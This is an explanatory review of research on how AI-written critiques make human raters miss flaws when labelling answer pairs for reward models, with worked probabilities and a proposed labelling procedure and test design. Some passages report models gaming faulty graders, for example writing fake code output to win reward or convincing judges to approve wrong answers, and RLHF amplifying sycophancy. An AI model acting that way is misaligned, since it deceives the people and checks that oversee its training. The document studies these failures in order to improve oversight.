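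By contrast, a checklist didn't help radiographers working with AI. In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), 14 radiographers interpreted five X-ray examinations with an AI system's output, then interpreted the same five again with a checklist as well. They gave 51 correct diagnoses out of 70 without the checklist and 47 with it. Three radiographers did worse and none did better, though the overall change wasn't significant.

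The researchers wanted the checklist to stop people from relying too much on the AI, but they chose only examinations that the AI got right. Becoming more skeptical of the AI could therefore only make a radiographer's performance worse. To test whether a checklist protects raters from a critic's omissions, a developer would have to include critiques that leave out a serious flaw.

### What the checklist adds to the reader's own routine

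Nartker's results suggest that a checklist works by making people decide about each item separately. An experiment on code review shows that this isn't always enough. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review code with two security flaws. One exposed sensitive data in an error message, and the other protected passwords with an outdated method. Some developers received no special instructions, while the rest were told to look for security problems. Two of the groups looking for security problems also received a checklist, one general and the other shorter and tailored to the code. The researchers asked these two groups to answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" for every item, and warned them if they left any unanswered.

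| Instructions | Found the exposed data | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, with a tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Asking people to look for security problems made a very large difference, and adding either checklist didn't significantly improve on that. Many who missed the weak password protection said they didn't know enough about the subject. One had considered the protection method during the review and thought it was a good choice. Making people decide on each item separately doesn't help those who don't know enough to decide correctly.

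A rater judging the file-opening code mainly for clarity might likewise need only a reminder to check its security. But Braz and colleagues analyzed only the two security flaws, so we can't tell whether the instruction made people miss other bugs. Raters who look only for security problems may overlook a wrong calculation.

Checklists also seem to work less well when they interfere with a person's own way of searching. Berbaum and colleagues suggest that narration did better than the checklist because narrators could look at the X-ray in whatever order they liked. Kok and colleagues expected checklists to help students more than radiologists because students don't yet have a mental checklist.

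Evidence from code review is similar but weak. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022), 70 developers, most of them new to reviewing, worked without help, with an ordinary checklist or with software that led them through a checklist step by step. The step-by-step version was linked to better results on a small code change, while the ordinary checklist was linked to finding more bugs, and faster, on one of the large changes. Wurzel Gonçalves told the Swiss research magazine Horizons that in complex tasks the guided version "limits the individual approach". Participants found few bugs in any condition, which makes the comparison less reliable.

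These results favor giving raters a short list of serious flaws that they rarely check for on their own and that the critic often misses. Raters should be free to go through the list in any order. At ten seconds per item, an 18-item list adds three minutes to the rating of each answer, and a 90-item list adds fifteen.

The wording of checklist items probably matters too. A rater can tick "the code is secure" without reading the path check. If the item instead says "mark the line that stops files outside the folder from opening", the rater has to find that line and will probably read it. Raters also need to be able to reread the answer while they fill in the list. Kok and colleagues cite a study of heart and lung diagnosis in which a checklist improved accuracy only if people could re-examine the patient's information after their initial diagnosis.

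Narration would let raters check the answer in any order while saying or typing which part they were checking and what they were looking for. This record would also help a developer see whether a rater had overlooked the path check or considered it and accepted it. But Berbaum's readers were describing images, and talking could interfere more with reading text than with looking at images, since talking and reading both use language.

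### Rubrics for comparing answers

Some developers have raters score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. A rubric might draw raters' attention to flaws that a critique leaves out, but it can also confine their attention to the criteria it lists.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) compared rubrics with choices between two answers, using practicing lawyers as raters. For each of 30 legal tasks, the researchers asked an AI model for answers with excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. On each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric written by legal experts or compared the same three in pairs.

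The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order of quality. On a scale where 1 means exactly the right order and 0 means no relationship, the comparisons averaged 0.908 and the rubrics 0.150. The comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for a rubric score.

This is strong evidence about overall quality but weaker evidence about missed flaws, because the researchers didn't plant errors in the answers. A well-reasoned answer can also contain a false statement that a clumsy one avoids, and a rubric that penalized the false statement would put the answers in the "wrong" order. The researchers suggest that rubrics could guide comparisons instead of producing scores. A rater could check both answers against a few criteria and then choose freely between them, which would suit preference labels well.

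Long rubrics may also make raters too strict, as has happened with AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of human raters. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested AI judges on answers that people had labeled as either faithful to a set of source passages or containing invented claims. The judges had either no checklist or one with 3, 6 or 10 general checks. The last column of the table gives sensitivity (d′), calculated from the published rates.

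| Number of checks | Flawed answers caught | Sound answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 19.4% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 92.5% | 22.5% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 96.2% | 44.4% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 95.0% | 58.8% | 1.4 |

With three checks, the AI judges caught more flawed answers and rejected only a few more sound ones. With ten, they rejected most of the sound answers and became worse at telling sound answers from flawed ones. The checks forbade even mild synthesis of several passages, which the human labelers had accepted. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists don't always improve AI judges' evaluations. Human raters may respond differently, but a developer who counts only the flaws they catch could keep adding items without noticing that they are rejecting more sound answers.

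### Repairing the known flaw before reading again

Checklists and narration leave the known flaw in place, where it may continue to occupy the rater's attention. When airport screeners in the United States notice something suspicious in an X-ray of a bag, they instead take the item out and scan the bag again.

Cain, Biggs and colleagues (2014), in *A Little Bit of History Repeating*, tested this approach by having people search displays of letter-like shapes for up to two Ts. When someone clicked on a T, the display disappeared and later came back without that T. It returned after half a second in one experiment and after three to five different displays in the others.

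| When the display returned | Participants | Found the faint T when it was alone | Found the faint T after an obvious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| After half a second | 12 people from a university | 59.6% | 50.4% |
| After three to five other displays | 58 people from the same university | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| After three to five other displays | 29 airport security officers | 60.5% | 63.4% |

Satisfaction of search remained when the display came back immediately, but there was no sign of it after a delay. Extra search time can't explain the difference, because people had up to 15 more seconds with the returning display in both cases. The percentages for the faint T after an obvious one include only displays where people found the obvious T first. Becker's group showed that this way of counting exaggerates satisfaction of search, which makes its absence after the delay more convincing.

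Cain and colleagues think that searching other displays before returning to the first clears the found target from working memory. This delay worked even when a colored border told people they had seen the display before, which is encouraging because raters would usually recognize an answer on a second reading. But the researchers caution that real scenes may be easier to remember than abstract shapes, and so more likely to bring back the earlier search. They recommend testing the method in each field before adopting it.

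For text, the rater would first confirm the flagged flaw, such as the poor error message. The developer would then correct only that message. After judging a few other answers, the rater would read the corrected code and report any remaining problems. None of Cain's experiments used text, so the benefit for raters is only a prediction.

The correction itself may not help. Cain and Mitroff (2013), in *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search*, found that people did better on the rest of the search if the found target vanished or changed to a conspicuous color, but not if an ordinary non-target shape replaced it. A corrected error message is more like a replacement than a removal, because the rater still sees a message in the same place and may remember what was wrong with the original.

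Deleting the message would be closer to what worked, but it could leave the code broken or a paragraph without its main point. Marking the flaw as already dealt with would be simpler. In the letter displays, people could easily ignore a colored shape once they knew what it was. But in a long answer, a bright highlight might keep drawing the rater's attention back to the flaw, as the red boxes seem to have done in the mammogram experiments.

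The delay may matter more than the repair. Cain and colleagues always removed the found T before the display returned, so their results don't show whether the delay alone would have been enough. A developer could compare raters who return to a corrected answer with raters who return to the original after the same delay. If both groups find the path check equally often, the correction is unnecessary.

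A second reading takes a lot of time for long answers. If the first takes six minutes and the second four, a rater who could have judged ten answers an hour will judge only six. The developer could save some of that time by having raters reread only the answers in which the critic found nothing but minor flaws. A different rater could also read the corrected version, which would take longer than rereading, but that rater would have no memory of the original flaw.

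Repairs can change more than the developer intends. An AI model asked to improve the error message might rewrite the whole function and fix the path check too, so the rater could not find the security problem. It might also introduce a new bug, which the rater would then count against the original answer. Raters who know that someone corrected the code may also assume that this person checked the rest. The developer therefore needs to compare the two versions line by line and ask raters to base their final preference on the original answer, with all its flaws. Otherwise the reward model could learn to favor answer A because of a correction that A never contained.

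## Working out when a missed flaw changes the preference label

A rater can miss a flaw and still choose the better answer. If answer B in the file-opening case deleted the user's files, A would be better despite its faulty path check, and a rater who missed that fault could still correctly pick A. Whether a missed flaw changes the label depends on the task and on what else the rater noticed.

### Tasks that one flaw can settle

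If a program must pass every test, a single bug makes it fail. A rater who finds one bug and stops looking gives the right verdict, so satisfaction of search does no harm. The rater can still get the verdict wrong by finding no real flaw, perhaps because they trust a critique that mentions only style.

OpenAI collected similar labels for PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human judgments on single steps in solutions to math problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used these judgments only up to the first incorrect step. They reasoned that without a final answer to check, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. Anything a rater misses after that mistake doesn't affect the label.

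Missing an earlier mistake does matter. Suppose a solution goes wrong at step 4 and again at step 9, and a critic flags only step 9. A rater who accepts the flag and looks no further is right to reject the solution, but wrongly marks step 4 as correct. A model trained to score steps from such labels would learn to approve the mistake in step 4. The rater therefore has to check every step before the flagged one, but none after it. Such labels are hard to get right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors, cites a figure of about 20% wrong labels for PRM800K.

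The labeling rules also affect which flaw counts as the first. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that a proof doesn't justify, even if the step is true. ProcessBench, a test of how well models find errors in solutions, counts a missing justification only if it affects whether the solution is valid.

In other tasks, the rater has to find every flaw. *BioPRM* (2026) labels the steps of biology protocols, where an early error doesn't automatically make the later steps wrong, so a rater has to judge each one. In the rubrics used by *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), good features add points and bad behavior subtracts them, so missing any flaw that the rubric covers changes the score.

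A single flaw in one answer is enough to decide a comparison if it outweighs everything wrong with the other answer. Otherwise, the rater needs to fairly judge how serious each answer's flaws are in total.

### A worked example

Suppose answer A has a minor flaw of severity 1 and a serious one of severity 3, while answer B has one moderate flaw of severity 2. A's flaws add up to 4 and B's to 2, so B is better. The rater adds up the severities of the flaws they notice in each answer, prefers the answer with the lower total, and guesses if the totals are equal.

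Without a critique, the rater has a 58.3% chance of finding each flaw, whether or not they find the others. Lay people found a faint face in a forest scene 58.3% of the time when it was alone, and 48.1% of the time, the rate used below, when it was beside an obvious one. Rates for text may be quite different, so the results only illustrate the reasoning.

A rater who finds the serious flaw counts at least 3 against A and at most 2 against B, and so always chooses B. This happens 58.3% of the time. In the other 41.7% of cases, the choice depends on the two smaller flaws:

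| What the rater notices after missing the serious flaw | Chance | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both smaller flaws | 0.583 × 0.583 = 34.0% | 1 | 2 | A (wrong) |
| Only A's minor flaw | 0.583 × 0.417 = 24.3% | 1 | 0 | B (right) |
| Only B's moderate flaw | 0.417 × 0.583 = 24.3% | 0 | 2 | A (wrong) |
| Neither | 0.417 × 0.417 = 17.4% | 0 | 0 | A guess, right half the time |

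The rater is right in 24.3% of these cases plus half of 17.4%, or 33.0%. Overall, the probability that the label is right is 0.583 + 0.417 × 0.330 = 0.721.

Suppose a critique flags A's minor flaw and B's moderate flaw but omits A's serious one. The rater starts with 1 against A and 2 against B, and will correctly choose B only if they find the serious flaw themselves. The label is now right 58.3% of the time. This is worse than without the critique, even though everything in the critique is true and the rater searches as well as before, because the unaided rater sometimes missed B's flaw too and chose correctly by luck.

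If the flags also make the rater search less thoroughly, so that the rater finds the serious flaw only 48.1% of the time, the label is right 48.1% of the time. About 14 points of the 24-point drop come from what the critique left out, and about 10 come from the weaker search.

If the critique names the serious flaw and the rater accepts it, the label is always right. Let q be the share of cases in which this happens, and assume that in the rest the critique flags only the two smaller flaws. The critique does as much good as harm when

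q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.583 = 0.721, or q = (0.721 − 0.583) / (1 − 0.583) = 33%

If the critic's flags suppress search, it has to name the serious flaw (0.721 − 0.481) / (1 − 0.481), or 46%, of the time to break even. In the code-review experiment by Tufano's team, GPT-4 named 42% of the planted issues. A critic that named the serious flaw 42% of the time would improve the labels in this example if its flags didn't suppress search, but make them worse if they did.

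The break-even point also rises when flaws are harder to find. Without suppression, it equals the chance that an unaided rater chooses correctly after missing the serious flaw, which simplifies to (1 − p²) / 2 if p is the chance of finding each flaw. Raters in the summary experiment by Saunders's team found 27% of the planted flaws without help. At that rate, the critic would have to name the serious flaw 46% of the time even if its flags didn't affect the search.

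Apart from suppression, all the harm from the partial critique comes from its flag on B. If the critique flags only A's minor flaw, as in the file-opening case, a rater who misses the serious flaw still chooses B whenever they also miss B's flaw. The label is then right with probability 0.583 + 0.417 × 0.417, or 75.7%, slightly better than with no critique. If the flag makes the rater search A less well, the probability falls to 0.481 + 0.519 × 0.417, or 69.7%, slightly worse than with no critique. A true but incomplete critique can therefore mislead a rater without suppression, but only if it makes the better answer look worse by comparison.

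### Adding more raters

Developers often ask several people to judge the same pair. The table shows the results if five raters judge A and B independently and the majority decides. The last column gives B's lead in score over A, found by solving the reward model's formula in reverse. If a share P of the labels favors B, the lead that best fits them is ln(P / (1 − P)).

| Situation | One label right | Majority of five right | B's lead in the reward model |
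|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 72.1% | 86% | 0.95 |
| Serious flaw omitted | 58.3% | 65% | 0.34 |
| Serious flaw omitted, search suppressed | 48.1% | 46% | −0.08 |

In the last row, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and a reward model that fits the labels scores A above B. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same point about raters under stress: if conditions push many people's judgments in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the error, even when each person judges independently. The paper proposes an audit to look for such a bias but doesn't measure one.

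Some evidence suggests that human raters' errors don't cancel out. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of ratings of prompts' harmfulness. The majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had erred equally in both directions, the averages should have moved much less.

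### Random and systematic errors

Suppose raters mislabel 5% of all pairs. If the mistakes are random, about 95% of the labels are right for every kind of answer. If the mistakes all fall in the tenth of pairs where a security flaw decides which answer is better, half of the labels on those pairs are wrong, and the reward model can't learn from them that security matters. The developer would measure 95% accuracy either way. A critic that regularly misses one type of flaw could concentrate the mistakes like this.

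In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two patterns by training small language models to do sums with a deliberately faulty automatic grader. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the models' final performance. If a grader randomly rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, right answers still earn more on average (0.9 points versus 0.2), so the model learns in the right direction, but from a weaker signal.

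Errors that depended on what the model wrote could do much more damage. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by made-up output, and nearly all their answers became wrong. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with a perfect grader.

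The grader's overall error rate didn't predict the damage. In another test, the grader accepted wrong answers close to the correct sum, and Egashira and colleagues then made it accept only those on one side, either too high or too low. The one-sided grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because it pushed them steadily in one direction.

Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across their 58 studies, with exceptions in both directions. One model scored 72% on a math test when the grader reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, close to the 76% it scored without grader errors, but another model's performance collapsed when 30% of verdicts were reversed. In another study, faulty program tests accepted some incorrect code, but the model didn't learn to exploit them and its accuracy on new problems was unaffected. These graders were automatic,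 so the results apply to human raters only by analogy.

### When training would favor the hidden flaw

If raters overlook a flaw, the reward model doesn't penalize it. But training makes the flaw more common only if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a similar condition for flattery. Training increases agreement with the user's stated belief if, among the answers a chatbot already gives, those that agree earn more reward. The insecure answer A could score higher because leaving out a proper check made the code shorter and easier to read.

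The flaw also has to be something the model can repeat in other answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", using other AI models as judges. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model mostly memorized it for that question alone, but a judge's errors about a whole category spread to new questions. The researchers set the judge's verdicts by hand on 12 of the 750 training questions, all about capitals of former states, which one model had answered correctly. They then counted how often that model refused to answer new questions about such capitals, including only questions whose answers it had known before training. It refused 5% of them when the judge had accepted all 12 answers and 90% when the judge had rejected all 12.

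The errors that spread in this way were wrongful rejections, while a critic's omissions mostly lead to wrongful approvals. But the researchers also found that a grader's preference for a certain form of answer spread. When the grader favored long answers, the models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A rater who misses a wrong date may therefore do only local damage, whereas one who approves a coding habit, such as checking only how a file path begins, could spread it to many programs. Yue and Vance didn't test longer answers, so this is a prediction.

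Reward models trained on human labels also rely too heavily on superficial features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 2,500 training pairs and found that when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen that answer just 54.4% of the time. The researchers then made new pairs that differed mainly in jargon, and reward models trained on the full data disagreed with the human majority on more than half of them. Further training on pairs in which the jargon-filled answer lost reduced the disagreement by about 17 points. This is consistent with the models having exaggerated a small bias in the labels, but something else in the original training could have caused the same problem.

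### Errors on close pairs

A missed flaw is most likely to reverse a label when the two answers otherwise seem about equally good. *Aligning to Illusions* tested how much reversed labels matter by swapping 30% of the labels used to train reward models. Swapping the labels on the pairs with the clearest difference left most of the signal intact, while swapping the labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it.

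In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) found a case where errors on similar pairs did little harm. They used an AI judge to train a program to balance a pole on a cart. The judge got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong, mostly those between nearly identical images, but the program still learned the task. It failed when errors were equally frequent but random. In simulated walking and running tasks, however, errors on pairs that the reward model couldn't yet tell apart usually did more damage than random ones.

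The results are compatible because two options can seem equally good for different reasons. If they are about equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm. But if one has a hidden flaw, as in the file-opening case, the label may be the reward model's only information about the difference.

Some systematic errors do little harm because they affect both answers equally. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a consistent shift in the ratings barely affected a reward model, while random errors made it steadily less accurate. A critic that misses typos equally often in both answers would likewise rarely change the preference label.

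Using several AI critics may not solve the problem if they miss the same flaws. Yue and Vance tried a majority vote of five judges, but their models still refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals of former states that they could previously name. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained models against an AI judge until it approved 94% of their answers, but only 20% were correct. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the errors, even under a strict approval rule.

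## Building the labelling procedure and testing it on one's own raters

Extra AI judges add little when they all miss the same flaw, so a labeling procedure should also preserve raters' ability to find flaws on their own. Each experiment described so far tested only one or two safeguards. None tested a complete procedure with people choosing between AI answers, so a developer who combines the better-supported safeguards still has to test the combination.

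### The procedure in four steps

1. The rater reads both answers without a critique, lists the flaws in each, marks where they are, and records which answer is better.
2. The rater sees a critique of each answer and accepts or rejects every complaint. The critic has examined both answers equally thoroughly, and each critique states what the critic didn't check.
3. The rater searches both answers for a few named types of flaw and marks the passage that settles each point.
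4. The rater records the final label and names the flaw that decided it, whether or not the verdict has changed.

Most of the support for the first step comes from studies of images. Kunar's lay readers missed fewer cancers when they gave a verdict before seeing the software's boxes. There is also some evidence from text. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators lists of errors in machine-translated news and asked them to correct the lists. Each list came from the translator's own earlier reading, a colleague or an AI system, and the researchers didn't tell them which. Translators given their own lists deleted about a tenth of the entries and added 30% more for translations from Chinese and 41% more for translations into German.

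For every 100 errors the AI systems marked, translators working from scratch marked about 270. Translators who started with the AI's 100 kept or changed 71 to 75 of them and added 174 to 202, ending with roughly 245 to 277. Those who reread their own 270 ended with about 320 to 350. These totals are approximate because the published percentages are averages across translators. They suggest that translators found more errors overall by reading a second time, but not by starting a single reading from an AI list. The second reading took extra time, while starting from the AI's list took slightly less time than working from scratch.

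The case for equal thoroughness in the second step rests on reasoning alone. In the worked example with two answers, an incomplete critique made the better answer look worse. The developer should therefore use the same critic, instructions and amount of computation for both answers. The number of complaints can still differ, since one answer may really be worse.

The headline experiment indirectly supports including a statement of what the critic didn't check, because people stopped trusting unstamped headlines once the verified ones had a stamp. To write this statement, the developer needs to know what the critic misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that no system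 found were all places where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. A critique from such a system could warn raters that the system often doesn't detect missing information. Combining several critics would leave fewer gaps to list, but would probably also produce more false complaints, which Litvak didn't count.

Evidence from text suggests that most raters can reject false complaints, but some accept most of them. Riley and colleagues added false errors to some of the error lists by marking one or two words that no translator had objected to. On average, translators left 13% of these marks unchanged in the Chinese texts and 25% in the German ones, but one translator left 79% unchanged. A random mark on a sound phrase is easy to reject, so a well-argued false complaint would probably fool more people.

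The support for the third step is mixed. Checklists helped medical students find more abnormalities. Code reviewers benefited from an instruction to look for security problems, but adding a checklist didn't help further. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar step to produce video descriptions. Experts first label features that people often overlook, such as a slight camera shake. An AI model then drafts a description, and the experts criticize it until it is accurate. The researchers found this method more accurate than having people edit descriptions by hand, but that result doesn't show how much the early labels contributed.

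The rater should look for each type of flaw without seeing the critic's view on it. When Xu and colleagues had people answer smaller questions without the model's answers, those people didn't show the over-reliance seen in people who were given its suggestions. But they also lost much of the benefit of the suggestions, and were 25 percentage points less accurate than the other group on questions the model got right. The procedure gives the critique first and the independent questions afterwards, which is meant to keep the benefit of the model's help while reducing over-reliance. This order and the choice of questions are based on reasoning rather than direct tests. Litvak's result suggests including a question about omissions, such as "What does the user need that this answer leaves out?"

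The fourth step asks for a reason even when the verdict stays the same, because people avoid responses that create extra work. *Bias in the Loop* reports a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, some of whom had to supply the right value whenever they marked an AI's figure as wrong. They corrected fewer errors than participants who only had to mark the errors. If raters had to explain only their changes, they would have a similar incentive to keep their first verdict. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, so paying raters more may not solve the problem. The participants were checking AI output, but their task was to read emissions figures in tables.

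### A shorter version for easy pairs

Many pairs don't need all four steps. Jain and colleagues tested a way to identify such cases in fact-checking. They ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. When confidence was above 62%, they accepted the AI's verdict. People judged the remaining 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Combining it with human judgments raised accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people also saw quoted evidence. The researchers chose a cut-off that worked well on these same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

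A developer could likewise call a pair easy if the critic nearly always prefers the same answer when run repeatedly. But a consistent critic can still miss a flaw. Zouhar and colleagues found that translators marked at least one error in 12% of cases where the AI had marked none. A safer procedure would be to have a rater read an easy pair once, without a critique, and record a verdict and the flaw that decided it. Without a critique, the rater can't assume that an answer has no flaws because the critic mentioned none.

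The developer should also put a random tenth of the easy pairs through the full procedure. If the later steps change many of those labels, the pairs weren't easy. Suppose 70% of pairs count as easy. With the random checks, 63% of pairs get the short version and 37% get the full one. If the short version takes four minutes and the full one takes twelve, the average is about seven minutes per pair. Experiments with raters support sorting by confidence, but the random checks are supported only by reasoning.

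### A test with two planted flaws

The full procedure is worth its cost only if critiques actually make a developer's raters miss flaws. To find out, the developer can plant a serious flaw, X, in an answer and vary a second flaw, Y. In the file-opening code, X is the faulty path check and Y is the poor error message. The test has four arms, or sets of judgments made under the same conditions:

| Arm | Path check (X) | Error message (Y) | Critique |
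|---|---|---|---|
| Y absent | Faulty | Good | None |
| Y unflagged | Faulty | Poor | None |
| Y flagged | Faulty | Poor | Correctly criticizes the message |
| False flag | Faulty | Good | Wrongly criticizes the message |

The developer counts how often raters in each arm catch the faulty path check. If they catch it less often when Y is present but unflagged than when Y is absent, the cause is satisfaction of search in the strict sense, since nobody has pointed anything out. The count should include raters who never noticed the poor message, because leaving them out would bring back the selection problem that Becker's group identified.

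The difference between Y flagged and Y unflagged is the critique's total effect. To separate distraction from trust in the critic's silence, the developer can tell half the raters in the flagged arm that the critic examined only the error messages, and the other half that it examined the whole answer. If raters told "only the error messages" catch the path check less often than raters in the unflagged arm, the flag has distracted them. If those told "the whole answer" catch it even less often, they have taken the silence as approval. The developer should ask afterwards what raters thought the critic had checked, since some may forget or disbelieve what they were told.

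Raters in the false-flag arm should also learn that the critic examined only the error messages. They then see the same code as raters in the arm with Y absent, with only a false complaint added. A lower detection rate than in that arm would mean that merely checking a complaint takes attention away from the rest of the code. If detection falls when the complaint is true but not when it is false, confirming a real flaw is the more likely cause. The false-flag arm also shows how many raters accept a false complaint.

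Each answer needs a second version in which the path check is correct. False reports on these versions help the developer tell whether raters are worse at detecting the flaw or less willing to report it. Including the correct versions also keeps raters from learning to expect a serious flaw every time. Raters should mark the faulty line and explain the problem, so that a vague suspicion doesn't count as a find. Whoever scores the explanations shouldn't know which arm they came from.

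The test also needs many different answers, because a result for one path check may not apply to a wrong date or a missing warning. Recchia and colleagues built part of their collection by asking AI models to insert flaws into solutions. Experts reviewed these and rewrote some, and a developer could do the same. The developer should first run a small trial to discard flaws that nearly everyone or nearly no one catches without help. Each rater should see only one version of an answer.

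Finally, the developer can repeat the flagged arm using the four-step procedure instead of showing the critique immediately. If raters then catch X as often as they do when Y isn't flagged, the procedure has prevented the loss.

### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose critiques cause a drop as large as the one for lay people in the forest study, from 58% to 48%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, the number of judgments needed in each arm is

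n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real drop. With rates of 0.58 and 0.48, n is 7.84 × 0.4932 / 0.01, or about 390 per group. Splitting the flagged arm makes five groups, so the test needs about 1,950 judgments of answers with a faulty path check, plus judgments of answers with a correct one.

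Smaller effects require far more data. Detecting a fall from 58% to 53% takes about 1,550 judgments per arm. If a test with 390 per arm finds no difference at all, the data would still be consistent with a loss of up to about 7 points.

The formula treats every judgment as independent, but judgments by the same rater tend to resemble one another. If each rater judges m answers, all in one arm, the developer has to multiply n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. With 20 answers per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and each arm needs about 760 judgments from 38 raters. *Bias in the Loop* estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier annotations of the same kind, which would raise n from 390 to about 490 judgments per arm.

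Having every rater work in all the arms reduces this problem, because a skilled rater then raises the detection rate in every arm. The analysis still has to account for differences in how raters respond to critiques and in how hard the answers are. Raters may start looking for planted flaws once they have noticed a few, so most of the answers they judge should contain none.

### A second rater without the critique

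The developer can also give some pairs to a second rater who sees neither the critique nor the first rater's verdict. The evidence for this practice comes from radiology, where two people often read the same mammogram.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists each read without knowing the other's opinion. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82. The second readers also recalled 530 women without cancer whom the first readers had cleared.

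Readers seem to miss many of the same cancers. There were 866 cancers, including 162 that came to light in the two years after screening. The first readers found 71% of the 866, but the second readers found only 33% of the 250 that the first had missed. Some of the 162 were probably not visible at screening, but even if half of them weren't, the figures would be 78% and 49%. A second rater of AI answers may likewise overlook many of the subtle flaws that the first rater missed.

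It may help to hide the first reader's decision from the second. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied the mammograms of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made no difference.

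These professionals apparently followed a positive finding but didn't take a negative one as extra reassurance, which is some evidence against a strong effect of silence. However, first readers clear about 95% of women, so second readers learned little from a negative decision. The study was also observational, and most centers either always showed the first decision or always hid it, so other differences between centers could have affected the results. Overall, about as many cancers were found whether or not the second reader saw the first decision. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which screening found 83% of cancers when the second reader worked blind and 76% when they didn't, though blind reading also led to more unnecessary biopsies.

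An independent second reader may help partly by being less cautious. Kunar describes a laboratory experiment in which pairs missed fewer rare cancers than individuals did. Pairs who searched together became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, while those who searched separately missed fewer because they were readier to call something a cancer. A second rater might similarly report doubtful flaws that the first had seen but let pass.

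The number of pairs that need a second rater depends on how often raters disagree. In *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, Geijer and Geijer (2018) reviewed 46 studies and found discrepancies in 0.4% to 22% of cases. At the lowest rate, it takes 250 second readings on average to find one discrepancy, and at the highest, fewer than five. A developer could start by assigning second raters to a random 5% of the pairs, then assign them more often to the kinds of pairs that produce the most disagreements. A third rater who sees both lists of flaws can settle the disputed labels.

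### Estimating how many flaws are left

Two raters and a critic will still miss some flaws. In a method called capture-recapture, ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's use in software inspection to 1992. Each inspector's list of defects counts as one catch, and defects on both lists correspond to the marked fish in the second catch.

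Suppose a person finds 30 flaws in a batch of answers, the critic finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The critic has found two-thirds of the flaws the person found. If it has also found two-thirds of all the flaws, there are 60 in total. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of flaws on both, here 30 × 40 / 20.

The estimate works only if the lists are independent. The second column shows what might happen if the person reads the critic's list first:

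| | Person worked blind | Person saw the critic's list first |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws on the person's list | 30 | 32 |
| Flaws on the critic's list | 40 | 40 |
| Flaws on both lists | 20 | 28 |
| Different flaws found | 50 | 44 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 46 |
| Estimated number unfound | 10 | 2 |

If the batch contains 60 flaws, 16 remain unfound instead of 10, because the person has mostly copied the critic's flaws and found fewer new ones. The copying also makes the person's list longer and the work look almost complete. The developer should therefore use the list the rater made in the procedure's first step, before seeing a critique.

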